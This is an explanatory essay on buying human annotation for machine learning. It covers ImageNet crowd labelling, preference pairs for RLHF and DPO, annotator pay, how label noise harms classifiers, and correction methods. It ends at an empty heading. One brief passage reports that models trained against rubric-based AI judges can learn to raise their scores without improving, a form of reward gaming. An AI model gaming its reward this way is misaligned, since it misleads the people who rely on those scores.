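# Paying for reliable human feedback: noisy labels, preference data and incentive-compatible elicitation

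## Why machine learning depends on paid human judgement

Human annotation means attaching judgements to data so that a machine-learning system can learn from them. A person looks at a photograph and confirms that it shows a dog, or reads two answers from a chatbot and picks the better one. Companies and researchers buy millions of these judgements, mostly through online platforms, from people they never meet. Some are wrong because people misread instructions, lack the necessary knowledge, hurry, or click at random, and these errors become part of the training data. Economists and computer scientists have proposed designing payments so that careful, honest answers earn the most, even when the buyer has no answer key. A payment rule with this property is called incentive-compatible.

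An annotator is a person who labels data or compares model outputs for pay, and the requester is the company or researcher who pays. A label is the answer an annotator records for one item. The noise rate of a dataset is the share of its labels that differ from what a careful, honest annotator would have given.

### From a click to a trained model

Paid workers helped label ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the procedure. Researchers typed the name of a category, such as "whippet", into several image search engines, added variants such as "whippet dog", and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw a set of candidate photographs with a definition of the category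 and a link to Wikipedia, and marked the ones that contained the object. *Neglected Free Lunch* (2023) reports a separate ImageNet annotation run, in which each page held 48 candidates and each paid task had ten pages. Amazon's 20% fee came to $4,060.80, which implies that the workers were paid roughly $20,300.

At least ten people voted on a sample of images from each category, and the researchers used those votes to work out how much agreement the category needed. Labelling an image as a Burmese cat might take five voters, and labelling one as a cat far fewer. People then voted on each remaining image until its label reached the required confidence. The image then entered the training set, which held 1,281,167 images in the version that the yearly ImageNet competition used from 2012. A classifier, which is a program that assigns items to categories, takes in an image and outputs a probability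 for each of 1,000 categories. The training procedure adjusts the classifier's internal parameters to raise the probability of the recorded label. Because the procedure has no way to check that label against the animal, a wrong label raises the probability of the wrong category.

These labels mattered a great deal. In 2012 a deep neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton beat every other entry in the competition by a significant margin, according to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). The labels were also very accurate, as Russakovsky and colleagues found only five errors when they checked 1,500 test images by hand. Crowd labels can be much worse. In an experiment in *Learning Supervised Topic Models for Classification and Regression from Crowds* (2018), an average of about 2.5 workers labelled each image. Their labels were right 69.2% of the time, and taking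 the majority answer raised this only to 76.9%. The two tasks differ, so the number of votes cannot explain the whole gap, but the experiment shows that two or three cheap labels per image can be unreliable.

Chatbots need another kind of label, because a request for a story about a wise frog has no correct category for an annotator to confirm. They are usually trained on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a label recording which one the annotator prefers. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, the annotator chats with a model and sees two possible replies at each of the model's turns. The annotator picks the more helpful and honest one, marks how strong the preference is, and continues the conversation. The researchers discarded pairs with the weakest preference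 and gave all the others equal weight. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI got more pairs from each prompt by hiring about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses. Four ranked responses yield six pairs and nine yield 36.

Both teams used the pairs to train a reward model, which takes in a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r, for how good the response is. The Bradley–Terry formula, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons, connects two such numbers to one click:

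P(annotator prefers response 1) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The probability given by the formula depends only on the difference between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair, which training tries to reduce, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the annotator's choice.

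When a reward model already scores the better response one point higher, a mistaken click changes the gap between the scores nearly three times as much as a correct click does. A correct click widens the gap in proportion to 0.27, the probability that the formula gave to the opposite choice, and a mistaken click narrows it in proportion to 0.73.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the trained reward model scores them automatically, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise its scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the objective as the average reward minus a penalty, β times a measure of how far the language model has moved from its starting point. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data. In an early RLHF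 study by Ouyang and colleagues, annotators preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

Rafailov and colleagues then showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the fact that the RLHF objective has an exact solution: the best possible model takes the starting model's probability for each response, multiplies it by exp(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving this for r gives β·log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt, where π is the probability that the new model assigns to the response and π₀ the probability under the starting model. Since Bradley–Terry needs only the difference between two rewards, the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that involves nothing except the language model's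 own probabilities:

loss = −log σ( β·log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − β·log(π(l)/π₀(l)) )

The letter w stands for the preferred response, l for the rejected one, and σ(z) for 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Training on this loss makes the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest adjustments coming from pairs that the model currently ranks in the opposite order to the annotator. This use of preference data is more direct than RLHF, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says, because it doesn't require a separate reward model.

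RLHF and DPO both assume that annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, choosing more or less at random when two responses are close in quality and reliably when one is far better. Neither loss has a term for annotators who never read the responses and so pick the better one half the time, however large the gap in quality.

### Why good feedback is scarce

The most obvious reason is the number of labels needed. *Microsoft COCO* (2014), a collection of images of everyday scenes, required labels for more than 2.5 million objects in 91 categories. Asking 91 yes-or-no questions about every image would have been prohibitively expensive, so the project grouped the categories and asked workers whether an image contained, for example, any animal. Eight workers still checked each image to avoid missing anything.

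Checking takes time too, and how much depends on the task. Seeing whether a box fits around an object is far quicker than drawing the box, so the ImageNet team had one worker draw it, another check the fit, and a third look for objects the first had missed. Long answers from a language model are harder to check. A reviewer verifying a medical explanation, for example, has to know the medicine or look it up. Anthropic's researchers in 2022 did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, even though these are among the easiest falsehoods to catch.

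Fewer people are also competent to judge models' answers as the models improve. *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), a report by the news agency AFP published in Dawn, describes a growing need for people who can judge answers in mathematics, chemistry or less common languages.

Many questions have no answer key. A program can test whether code runs, but no objective test can decide whether a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy is good, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a report on annotators from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Researchers call such tasks non-verifiable, and people often disagree when they judge them. Ouyang and colleagues' annotators agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, when random choices between two options would give 50%. In the Anthropic project, crowdworkers and researchers agreed only about 63% of the time. That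 team had selected its workers for the quality of their writing, guessing that good writers would judge well, and had never filtered them by the labels they gave.

### What machines have taken over

Because human judgement is so expensive and imprecise, developers have reason to use less of it, and in mathematics and coding they largely have. Under reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program compares the model's final answer with a known solution, or runs the code, and issues the reward without a person looking at the response. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this determines whether an answer is correct but not what else deserves a reward, such as style or length.

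For open-ended work, the substitute is AI feedback, in which a language model judges responses instead of a human annotator. The judge usually follows a rubric, a list of explicit criteria such as factual correctness, tone and presentation. Some of these systems need very little human input. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) used several leading models to score each response, took the median score on every criterion, and trained a smaller judge to reproduce it. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model being trained also writes the rubrics.

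Other systems still depend on preference labels. The method in *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) generates five candidate rubrics for each labelled pair, then refines or discards any that fail to reproduce the original preference. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a rubric writer and a judge that both learn from preference pairs. If the people who labelled the pairs were careless, these methods will search for rubrics that reproduce their careless choices.

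A model trained against a machine judge can learn to score higher without getting better. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) say that rubric-based judges are often imprecise, and they vary the criteria during training to make exploitation harder. Their method uses no new human annotation, and it raised scores on the full set of HealthBench, a test of medical answers, by 14.6%. To show that it also improved creative writing, they relied on human judges, who preferred the trained model's work to the original's 70.5% of the time.

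Anthropic, a leading AI laboratory, uses paid human judgement alongside other sources of data. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model released in July 2026, states that the company engages workers through data platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference data used in reinforcement learning, alongside synthetic data from other models and feedback from users. The summary does not state how much of the preference data comes from paid people, and one company's practice is weak evidence about the rest of the industry.

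The kind of work that people do has clearly changed. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have together paid billions of dollars for professionals to write down what counts as doing a job well. On one project, several hundred people wrote sample questions, then ideal answers, then detailed lists of criteria, spending several hours on each task. A carelessly written criterion can distort the reward for every response that the judge scores with it, rather than spoiling just one pair, as a careless click does.

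### How requesters buy annotation

Pay ranges from cents per task to hundreds of dollars an hour. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Medellín who works for five platforms, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to Dawn. At the same time, Outlier, a subsidiary of the data company Scale AI, listed expert work at $30 to $50 an hour. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026.

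Advertised rates tend to overstate what workers earn. The pseudonymous essayist circe, in *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, describes a friend who wrote mathematics problems for Outlier at $50 an hour. Half of his assigned tasks were reviews of other people's problems, at $25. Outlier paid him nothing for two hours of onboarding or for any problem that the model solved too quickly.

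That is one man's story at second hand, but survey evidence is consistent with it. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report that the union's Alphabet branch produced with the advocacy group TechEquity, is based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two thirds spent at least three more hours a week waiting at the computer for tasks, and only 30% were paid for such time. Three unpaid hours would cut the median wage to about $13.60 an hour. The percentages are rough because the sample is small and a union has an interest in such findings.

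The terms of payment matter as much as the rate. In an article that Mint carried in August 2026, an academic who interviewed ten workers in China and Australia found that American platforms generally pay on submission, while Chinese ones often pay only after the work has passed an assessment. Workers may not know whether a person or a program assessed their work, and they have little chance to appeal. Tasks are often timed, too. More than half of the union's respondents who had an estimated time per task felt that it was often too short for accurate work. In October 2026 the news site bianet reported on "Victoria", a communications expert whose client cut the time for each task and withheld pay for anything that ran over. Team leaders rarely answered questions about the changing guidelines. Her hours fell from twenty a week to three in her last fortnight, as new recruits took the tasks.

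Hourly pay rewards time at the screen, and pay per task rewards speed. Paying only for accepted work rewards whatever the assessor accepts, whether or not it is accurate, and a time limit penalises anyone who stops to look something up. In 2022, Anthropic researchers found very high-quality work easier to encourage on Upwork, a freelancing site where they could pay by the hour, whereas Mechanical Turk workers, who were paid per task, produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of it.

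### Four ways a label goes wrong

A wrong label carries no trace of why it is wrong, and the cause decides whether better-designed pay could have prevented it.

Sometimes annotators are unable to answer. In the union's survey, 87% of respondents said they regularly received tasks they were not adequately trained for. A bonus for accuracy does not give annotators the expertise they lack, although a higher rate may attract people who have it.

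Unclear instructions lead even capable annotators to make errors. Annotators for *NRC-GAMMA* (2021), a collection of gas-meter photographs, were told always to choose the next region anticlockwise when a dial seemed to fall between two regions. Without that rule, two careful people could record different answers from the same dial. For half-hidden people, ImageNet annotators drew boxes around only the visible part, because even researchers disagreed when they guessed at the rest. In such cases the requester needs to work out a better rule.

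Some disagreement is legitimate, because careful people can understand a question and still answer it differently. This is hard to separate from error in the 72.6% agreement rate that Ouyang and colleagues reported. If every pair had one right answer, and all annotators were equally accurate and made their mistakes independently, that rate would mean each annotator was right about 84% of the time, a noise rate of 16%. If some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, the real noise rate is lower, but we can't tell how much lower from the agreement rate alone. In an earlier project on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, though they were presumably making an effort. Paying people to agree would penalise those who honestly hold a minority view.

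Some errors come from low effort or dishonesty. The annotator could have given the right label but did not, because care takes time and the pay was the same without it. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) treats this as moral hazard, which in economics means that one party decides how careful to be and another bears much of the cost. Annotators know the quality of their own work, while the company sees at best a noisy pass or fail from some check. Only this source of error is directly an incentive problem, but it overlaps with the others. An annotator who could look up a fact and does not lacks effort more than knowledge, and a strict time limit discourages looking it up.

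### The argument for incentives

The case for paying by quality can be set out as five premises. It needs all of them.

1. **Noise is costly.** If models learned as well from careless labels as from careful ones, there would be no reason to pay extra for care. This is less obvious than it sounds. The subtitle of *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* claims that the later training of language models is "robust to erroneous rewards", though the errors in question are those of automatic checkers.
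2. **Much of the noise comes from behaviour that annotators could change.** Where the trouble is missing knowledge, vague guidelines or differences of taste, a cleverer bonus mostly pays people for things outside their control.
3. **Requesters can score quality without the true answer.** A requester who already had the right answer to every item would not need annotators. The score has to come from something else, such as a few items with known answers or the pattern of other people's reports.
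4. **Annotators respond to such scores by working, and not by finding shortcuts.** They might settle on a common answer in advance, or hand the item to a chatbot.
5. **The gain exceeds the cost of the alternatives.** A requester can also buy more votes per item, write clearer rules, hire fewer and better people, or give the job to a model with a rubric. ImageNet's builders got down to five errors in 1,500 images largely by asking more people.

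## What wrong labels do to a trained classifier

The premise that noisy labels do harm is easiest to test on a classifier, where a label is usually either right or wrong and, in the simplest case, the harm can be calculated exactly. The same share of wrong labels can do very different amounts of harm, depending on which labels are wrong.

### Three kinds of label noise

Noise is symmetric when every label has the same chance of being wrong and all the wrong answers are equally likely. An annotator who chooses random labels for some of the photographs, whatever they show, produces symmetric noise.

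Class-conditional noise depends on the true category. Suppose annotators are looking for abusive comments, and they miss 30% of them but never flag a harmless one. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, write ρ₊ for the share of positive items that annotators mislabel and ρ₋ for the share of negative ones. They show that the classifier that best fits the noisy labels calls an item positive only if its true probability of being positive is above

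(½ − ρ₋) / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

For the abusive comments, the threshold is 0.71 when it should be 0.5. The classifier therefore lets through a comment with a 60% chance of being abusive, and adding more labels of the same kind won't change that.

Instance-dependent noise varies from item to item, even within a category. A blurred photograph of a truck, for example, is easier to mistake for a car than a sharp one. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) describes one version, Massart noise, in which each item has its own error rate but the rate is below one half for every item. This limit matters because if most annotators give the same wrong answer about an item, extra labels only make the classifier more confident in that answer.

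### How noise shrinks the signal

Take two categories and symmetric noise at rate e, and suppose a classifier is wrong about a share R of the items. It disagrees with the recorded label in two situations. Either the label is right and the classifier is wrong, which happens on a share (1 − e)·R of items, or the label is wrong and the classifier is right, which happens on e·(1 − R). Adding the two gives

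disagreement = e + (1 − 2e)·R

Diochnos traces the formula to work by Angluin and Laird in 1988. It implies that a classifier with fewer true errors always disagrees less with the noisy labels, so the classifier that disagrees least is still the best one to pick. But the factor (1 − 2e) shrinks the differences between classifiers as noise increases. If two classifiers are wrong 5% and 10% of the time, their disagreement rates differ by five points with perfect labels. With 20% noise the rates are 23% and 26%, three points apart, and with 40% noise they are 41% and 42%.

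Random fluctuation in a measured rate falls with the square root of the number of labels, so detecting a gap half as wide takes four times as many labels. The number needed therefore grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2e)². At 20% noise, it takes 2.8 times as many labels as with clean labels, at 30% it takes 6.3 times as many, at 40% it takes 25 times as many, and at 50% no number is enough.

Diochnos proves a precise version. Suppose the learner picks whichever of N candidate classifiers disagrees least with the labels, one of the candidates is perfect, and the requester wants a true error rate below T with probability at least 1 − δ. It is enough to have

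2·ln(2N/δ) / (T²·(1 − 2e)²)

labels. With 1,000 candidates and both T and δ at 5%, this works out at about 8,500 labels when noise is close to zero, 23,500 at 20% noise and 212,000 at 40%. These are guarantees rather than forecasts, and fewer labels will often do.

Some annotators mislabel items on purpose, but under this guarantee that matters less than one might expect. Diochnos considers a saboteur who is given a random share e of the labels and chooses which of them to flip. The learner needs no more examples than it would if every label in that share were flipped. The result does not cover a saboteur who also chooses which items to tamper with, as a real one can.

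The formula also shows how the value of labels depends on an annotator's effort level, the share of items they treat carefully. If they are always right when careful and guess between two labels at random otherwise, an effort level of 60% means guessing on 40% of items and getting half of those wrong, a noise rate (e) of 20%. In general 1 − 2e equals the effort level, so the value of the labels is proportional to the square of the effort level. A hundred labels from this annotator are worth 36 perfect ones. If the annotator had left the 40 guessed items blank, and they were a random selection, the requester would have had 60 perfect labels. The guesses lower the value of the whole set because the requester can't tell them from the careful labels.

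### What a better label is worth

Suppose a requester's annotators are right 70% of the time, and paying more would raise that to 80%. The error rate e would fall from 0.3 to 0.2, so the factor 1 − 2e would rise from 0.4 to 0.6. Each label would then be as useful as (0.6/0.4)² = 2.25 of the old ones, so it would be worth paying up to 2.25 times as much per label.

A common alternative is to ask three people and take the majority answer. If each is right 70% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two are right with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4% of the time. That is nearly as accurate as one annotator who is right 80% of the time, but it takes three labels per item. The table compares ways of spending $1,000 when an ordinary label costs 10 cents.

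| Plan | Cost per item | Items labelled | Accuracy | Worth in perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One 70% annotator | 10¢ | 10,000 | 70% | 1,600 |
| Majority of three 70% annotators | 30¢ | 3,333 | 78.4% | 1,075 |
| One 80% annotator, paid 1.5 times as much | 15¢ | 6,667 | 80% | 2,400 |
| One 80% annotator, paid 2.25 times as much | 22.5¢ | 4,444 | 80% | 1,600 |

The majority vote comes last because, although its labels are cleaner, the money would have been better spent on labelling new items. Khetan and Lipton (2017) proved a similar result in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*: with a fixed budget and unlimited unlabelled data, labelling many examples once beats labelling fewer examples several times, provided worker quality is above a threshold. Their experiments, on ImageNet with simulated workers and on Microsoft COCO with real crowd labels, supported the method they based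 on this result.

The arithmetic assumes that there are two categories, that the noise is symmetric, that annotators make their mistakes independently, and that the learner picks the classifier with the lowest disagreement from a fixed collection. It also assumes that unlabelled items are free and unlimited. A hospital with only 3,000 scans can't spend its money on fresh ones, so asking three people about each scan may be its best option. Paying 2.25 times as much is the most that an improvement to 80% accuracy could be worth, and the arithmetic doesn't show that paying that much would produce it.

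Label noise shrinks the measured gap between two classifiers less when the errors are spread over several categories. With ten categories and 20% noise spread evenly over the nine wrong ones, the gap shrinks to 0.78 of its true size. If all the errors go to one look-alike category, the factor for telling those two categories apart is 0.6, the same as when there are only two categories.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, trained a language model to read a message and pick one of several named options, such as the department that should handle it. Another language model had written and labelled the 2,818 training messages. Deliberately introducing random errors into 20% of the labels cut accuracy from 86.9% to 83.5%, which is what about 1,098 clean messages would have achieved, so the noisy set was worth 39% as many clean messages. With half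 the messages, the figure was 34%. The two-category formula gives 36%, though the closeness is partly luck, as many of the questions had more than two options and each figure comes from a single training run.

The same number of errors harmed the classifier far more when each wrong label was the option most easily confused with the right one. Accuracy fell to 79.4%, and training on these messages worked only as well as training on 16% as many clean ones. A requester may therefore lose more from plausible mistakes than from random clicking. That would weaken the case for incentives, since better pay could most obviously stop random clicking.

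### When a network memorises the mistakes

The sample-size formula assumes a learner that can't memorise every label it sees, but large neural networks can. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes training several standard networks on a dataset whose true labels had been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels easily but did no better than chance on new data, since there was no pattern to learn. Common methods of restraining a network, known as regularisation, were neither necessary for good performance on real labels nor enough by themselves to ensure it.

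Memorisation undermines the rule of picking the classifier whose predictions differ least from the labels. A network that has memorised its training labels matches all of them, including the wrong ones, so it has learned to repeat the annotators' mistakes.

In practice the damage is usually smaller, because memorising takes time. *Memorization in image classification* (2026) notes that networks often learn the simpler structure in data before they fit the noise, so stopping training early can help. The damage also depends on where in the network the memorising happens. *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization* (2022) found that networks trained on entirely random labels still learned useful features of the images, as long as training used data augmentation, which means showing the network altered copies of each image. In these networks, only the last layers fitted the random labels.

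Memorisation also hides the noise from the requester. Under the assumptions of Diochnos's theorem, a perfect classifier disagrees with the labels at exactly the noise rate, so the requester can find that rate by measuring how often the best classifier disagrees with them. A network that has memorised wrong labels agrees with them, which makes the noise look lower than it is. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) added 40% symmetric noise to three language tasks, trained networks on them, and estimated the noise from the networks. After one pass through the data, the estimates were between 40.2% and 46.8%. Once the networks had fitted the wrong labels, most of the estimates were between 1% and 12%. A requester who checked only the finished model could conclude that the annotators had made few mistakes.

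### How people actually get labels wrong

Researchers have mostly studied noise that they added themselves, because they then know which labels are wrong. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) collected real human errors instead. They had three Mechanical Turk workers relabel each of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten categories with known labels, and called the result CIFAR-10N.

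The base pay was three cents for ten images, or $450 for all 150,000 labels, with a large bonus for workers who submitted more than the average number of tasks. The researchers did not use the known labels when they approved work, and rejected only people whose answers followed a fixed pattern. They had no comparison group on different terms, so we can't tell how much paying for quantity affected quality.

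About 18% of the labels were wrong. Taking the majority of the three labels, or a random one when all three differed, cut the noise rate to 9.03%. A deliberately bad set, which used a wrong label wherever at least one worker had given one, had a noise rate of 40.21%.

If workers had erred independently and spread their errors evenly over the other nine categories, the majority vote would have left about 6% of labels wrong, not 9%, and all three workers would have been right on 56% of images, not 60%. Instead, their mistakes clustered on the same images and the same wrong answers. They confused trucks and automobiles especially often.

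Wei and colleagues tested directly whether the noise depended on the image as well as its category. They sorted the images in each category into five groups of similar-looking ones and compared the groups' error patterns. Class-conditional noise would have produced nearly the same pattern in each group, but the patterns differed by more than chance could plausibly explain.

The second dataset, CIFAR-100N, has a hundred categories. One worker labeled each image, and 40.20% of the labels were wrong. For pine trees, shrews and streetcars, the most common answer was wrong, so asking more people the same question would have made things worse. Some of the labels counted as wrong did describe the image, and the workers needed a clearer question. For example, some photographs officially labeled "flatfish" show a man holding the fish, and workers tended to choose "man".

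To measure the effect on training, the researchers used the same type of network throughout and tested it on clean labels:

| Training labels | Share wrong | Accuracy after ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, original | treated as 0% | 92.9% |
| CIFAR-10N, majority of three | 9.0% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker per image | about 18% | 85.0% to 86.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, deliberately bad | 40.2% | 77.7% |
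| CIFAR-100, original | treated as 0% | 76.7% |
| CIFAR-100N | 40.2% | 55.5% |

Human errors also hurt the network's performance more than artificial ones. The network scored nine points higher when trained on class-conditional noise generated with the same error rates between categories as the deliberately bad set of human labels. On CIFAR-100N the difference was only 1.2 points. Human errors probably do more harm because people tend to mislabel ambiguous images, where the wrong label looks plausible, and the network memorised such labels more readily than artificial ones.

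The strongest evidence against paying for better labels comes from the same study. A training method called Divide-Mix separates labels that are probably clean from those that are probably wrong, and learns from the doubtful images much as if they had no labels. On the deliberately bad set it reached 92.6%, almost the same as ordinary training on perfect labels. One reason to pay annotators more anyway is that Divide-Mix worked less well on the harder task, CIFAR-100N, where it reached 71.1%, more than five points below ordinary training on the original labels. The peer loss, a training loss that doesn't require knowing the noise rates, reached 82.0% and 57.6% on the two sets.

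Test sets also contain wrong labels, which distort measurement rather than learning. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), researchers used an algorithm to find suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets and had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. Despite the paper's title, removing or correcting these errors did not change how models ranked on the benchmarks. The disagreement formula would predict this if the noise were symmetric, because symmetric noise narrows the gaps between classifiers but keeps their order.

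### Do current models still suffer?

Most models that companies train on bought labels today have already learned a great deal from other data, which makes them less dependent on any one label. Khan and Misri trained a simple word-counting classifier on the same corrupted labels as their language model. With 40% random noise, the simple classifier lost 19.5 points of accuracy and the language model lost 8.7. At 10% noise, the language model showed no detectable loss, although a single run can't rule out a loss of up to 1.7 points.

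A model with enough prior training can classify without labels for the task, so annotators' mistakes don't affect it. *Intrinsic Gradient Suppression for Label-Noise Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a test of this with CLIP, a model that has learned to match images with text and can sort photographs into categories it was never trained on. CLIP was less accurate without labels than when it was adjusted with noisy labels by methods designed to tolerate noise.

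Language models still pick up annotators' errors. *REALM* (2026) points out that standard fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task, gives the least competent annotator's labels the same weight as the best annotator's, so the model learns the errors of both. Its method instead estimates each annotator's expertise. Human labels for text can also be very inaccurate. *Find, Count and Fix* uses 50,000 news articles in four categories, each with three human labels, and taking the worst of the three gives a noise rate of 37.8%.

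The first premise mostly holds for classifiers, although a little random noise may barely affect a pre-trained model's performance. Noise of 20% or more clearly reduces performance, and does so more if the errors are systematic. The experiments used models that are small by current standards (395 million parameters in Khan and Misri's case), so they don't show how label noise would affect a frontier model.

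### Repairing labels after collection

A requester who already has noisy labels can try to correct them. The simplest method is majority voting, which gives each annotator's label equal weight. It works if annotators are right more often than not and make different mistakes.

The number of votes an item needs depends on the crowd's collective reliability, q. *Achieving Budget-optimality with Adaptive Schemes in Crowdsourcing* (2016) defines this as the average of (2p − 1)² over all the annotators, where p is the probability that an annotator is right. This equals the average of (1 − 2e)², where e is an annotator's error rate. *Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (2011) proves that the number of votes per item has to grow in proportion to (1/q)·log(1/error), where error is the target error rate for the final labels, and that a good algorithm needs no more than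 this.

Because of the squaring, two crowds with the same average accuracy can differ in collective reliability. A crowd in which everyone is right 75% of the time has a collective reliability of 0.25, while one in which half the people are always right and half toss coins has a collective reliability of 0.5. The second crowd therefore needs about half as many votes, provided that the requester can work out who the good annotators are.

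#### The Dawid–Skene model

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene proposed a model that gives each annotator a separate error rate for each true category and estimates these rates and the true answers together. The estimation starts from a rough guess at the answers, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between estimating the error rates and updating the answers.

Suppose the current estimates are that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are right 60% of the time, whatever the true category. Ana labels a photograph "dog" and the other two label it "not dog". If dogs and other animals are equally common, the two possibilities have these weights:

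- dog: 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144
- not dog: 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036

The probability of a dog is 0.144/(0.144 + 0.036), or 80%, so Ana's label outweighs the majority's. The second calculation updates the annotators' estimated accuracies. Ana gets credit for 0.8 of a right answer on this photograph and Ben for 0.2. If Ben's credits on three other photographs are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, his total is 2.2 out of 4, and his estimated accuracy falls from 60% to 55%. The first calculation is then rerun with the new accuracies, and the two alternate until the estimates stop changing.

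The model requires annotators whose errors are independent once the true category is known, and enough answers from each person to estimate their error rates. Two annotators who copy each other's answers look accurate because they agree. Anyone using the model also needs a reason to believe that annotators are mostly right, since a crowd that is right 80% of the time and one that is wrong 80% of the time produce the same pattern of agreement. The basic model does not include item difficulty, and CIFAR-10N shows that difficult items account for some of the shared errors.

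Khetan and Lipton's algorithm models the labels and the workers jointly, so it can estimate the quality of workers even when each example has only one label.

#### Confident learning

Confident learning, the method behind the test-set study, uses a classifier to look for labels that are probably wrong. The classifier predicts each item's label after training on the other items, so it can't have memorised the label in question. Each category's threshold is the average probability that the classifier gives to that category on items labelled with it. If the threshold for "dog" is 0.7 and a photograph labelled "cat" gets a probability of 0.8 for "dog", the method counts it as probably a mislabelled dog. Counting all such cases gives an estimate of how often each true category appears under each recorded label. The requester can then remove the suspect items and train again.

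In *Confident Learning* (2019), the method of that name outperformed other recent methods on CIFAR-10 and found many existing problems in ImageNet and other datasets. But it relies on a classifier trained on the same noisy labels, and if that classifier has learned the annotators' shared mistakes, it won't flag them. Another CIFAR-10 experiment, in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021), suggested that the errors confident learning flags do not match well with the ones people recognise. These are both good reasons to have people check the flagged labels, as the test-set researchers did.

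#### Loss correction

If the requester knows the noise rates, there is no need to find the wrong labels at all. Natarajan and colleagues change the loss so that the noise cancels out on average. Write ℓ(y) for the ordinary loss when the label is y, and ℓ(−y) for the loss when the label is the opposite one. The corrected loss is

[ (1 − ρ₋ᵧ)·ℓ(y) − ρᵧ·ℓ(−y) ] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

where ρᵧ is the share of items truly in category y that annotators mislabel, and ρ₋ᵧ is the same share for the opposite category.

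Suppose both noise rates are 20%, and a classifier gives a photograph of a dog an 80% chance of being a dog. Its ordinary loss is 0.22 if the label is "dog" and 1.61 if the label is "not dog". The corrected losses are −0.24 and 2.07. The label is right 80% of the time, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.24) + 0.2 × 2.07 = 0.22, the same as the ordinary loss with the correct label.

The correction widens the gap between the two possible losses from 1.39 to 2.31, a factor of 1/(1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋), so training on the corrected loss is more erratic and needs more data. The paper's results support this. On an artificial dataset that a straight line could divide perfectly, the corrected loss gave 98.5% accuracy with 40% of the labels wrong. On Heart, a real dataset with only 270 examples, it gave 83% accuracy at 20% noise and 57% at 40%.

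Requesters rarely know the noise rates. Natarajan and colleagues chose the values that worked best on noisy held-out data, and found that moderately wrong values usually did little harm. Liu and Chen, in *Machine-Learning Aided Peer Prediction*, estimate the rates by giving some items to two annotators. If annotators make errors independently, at the same rate e for both categories, two of them agree with probability (1 − e)² + e². An agreement rate of 68% therefore implies a noise rate of either 20% or 80%, and the requester has to assume that the annotators are better than chance to settle on 20%. When the noise rates differ between categories, Liu and Chen add a second equation based on the overall share of negative labels, which requires knowing how common each category really is.

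Not knowing how the labels are wrong can lead to more errors. *Classification with unknown class-conditional label noise on non-compact feature spaces* (2019) proves that two quite different situations can produce almost the same noisy data, and that a learner who can't tell them apart will make substantially more errors in one of them. A few clean labels can help. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026), a study of models that find names in text, reports that noise-tolerant losses work best when they match the labeller's actual errors, and that identifying those errors takes a small set of clean labels. The gain was between 0.8 and 2.0 points.

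#### When everyone guesses

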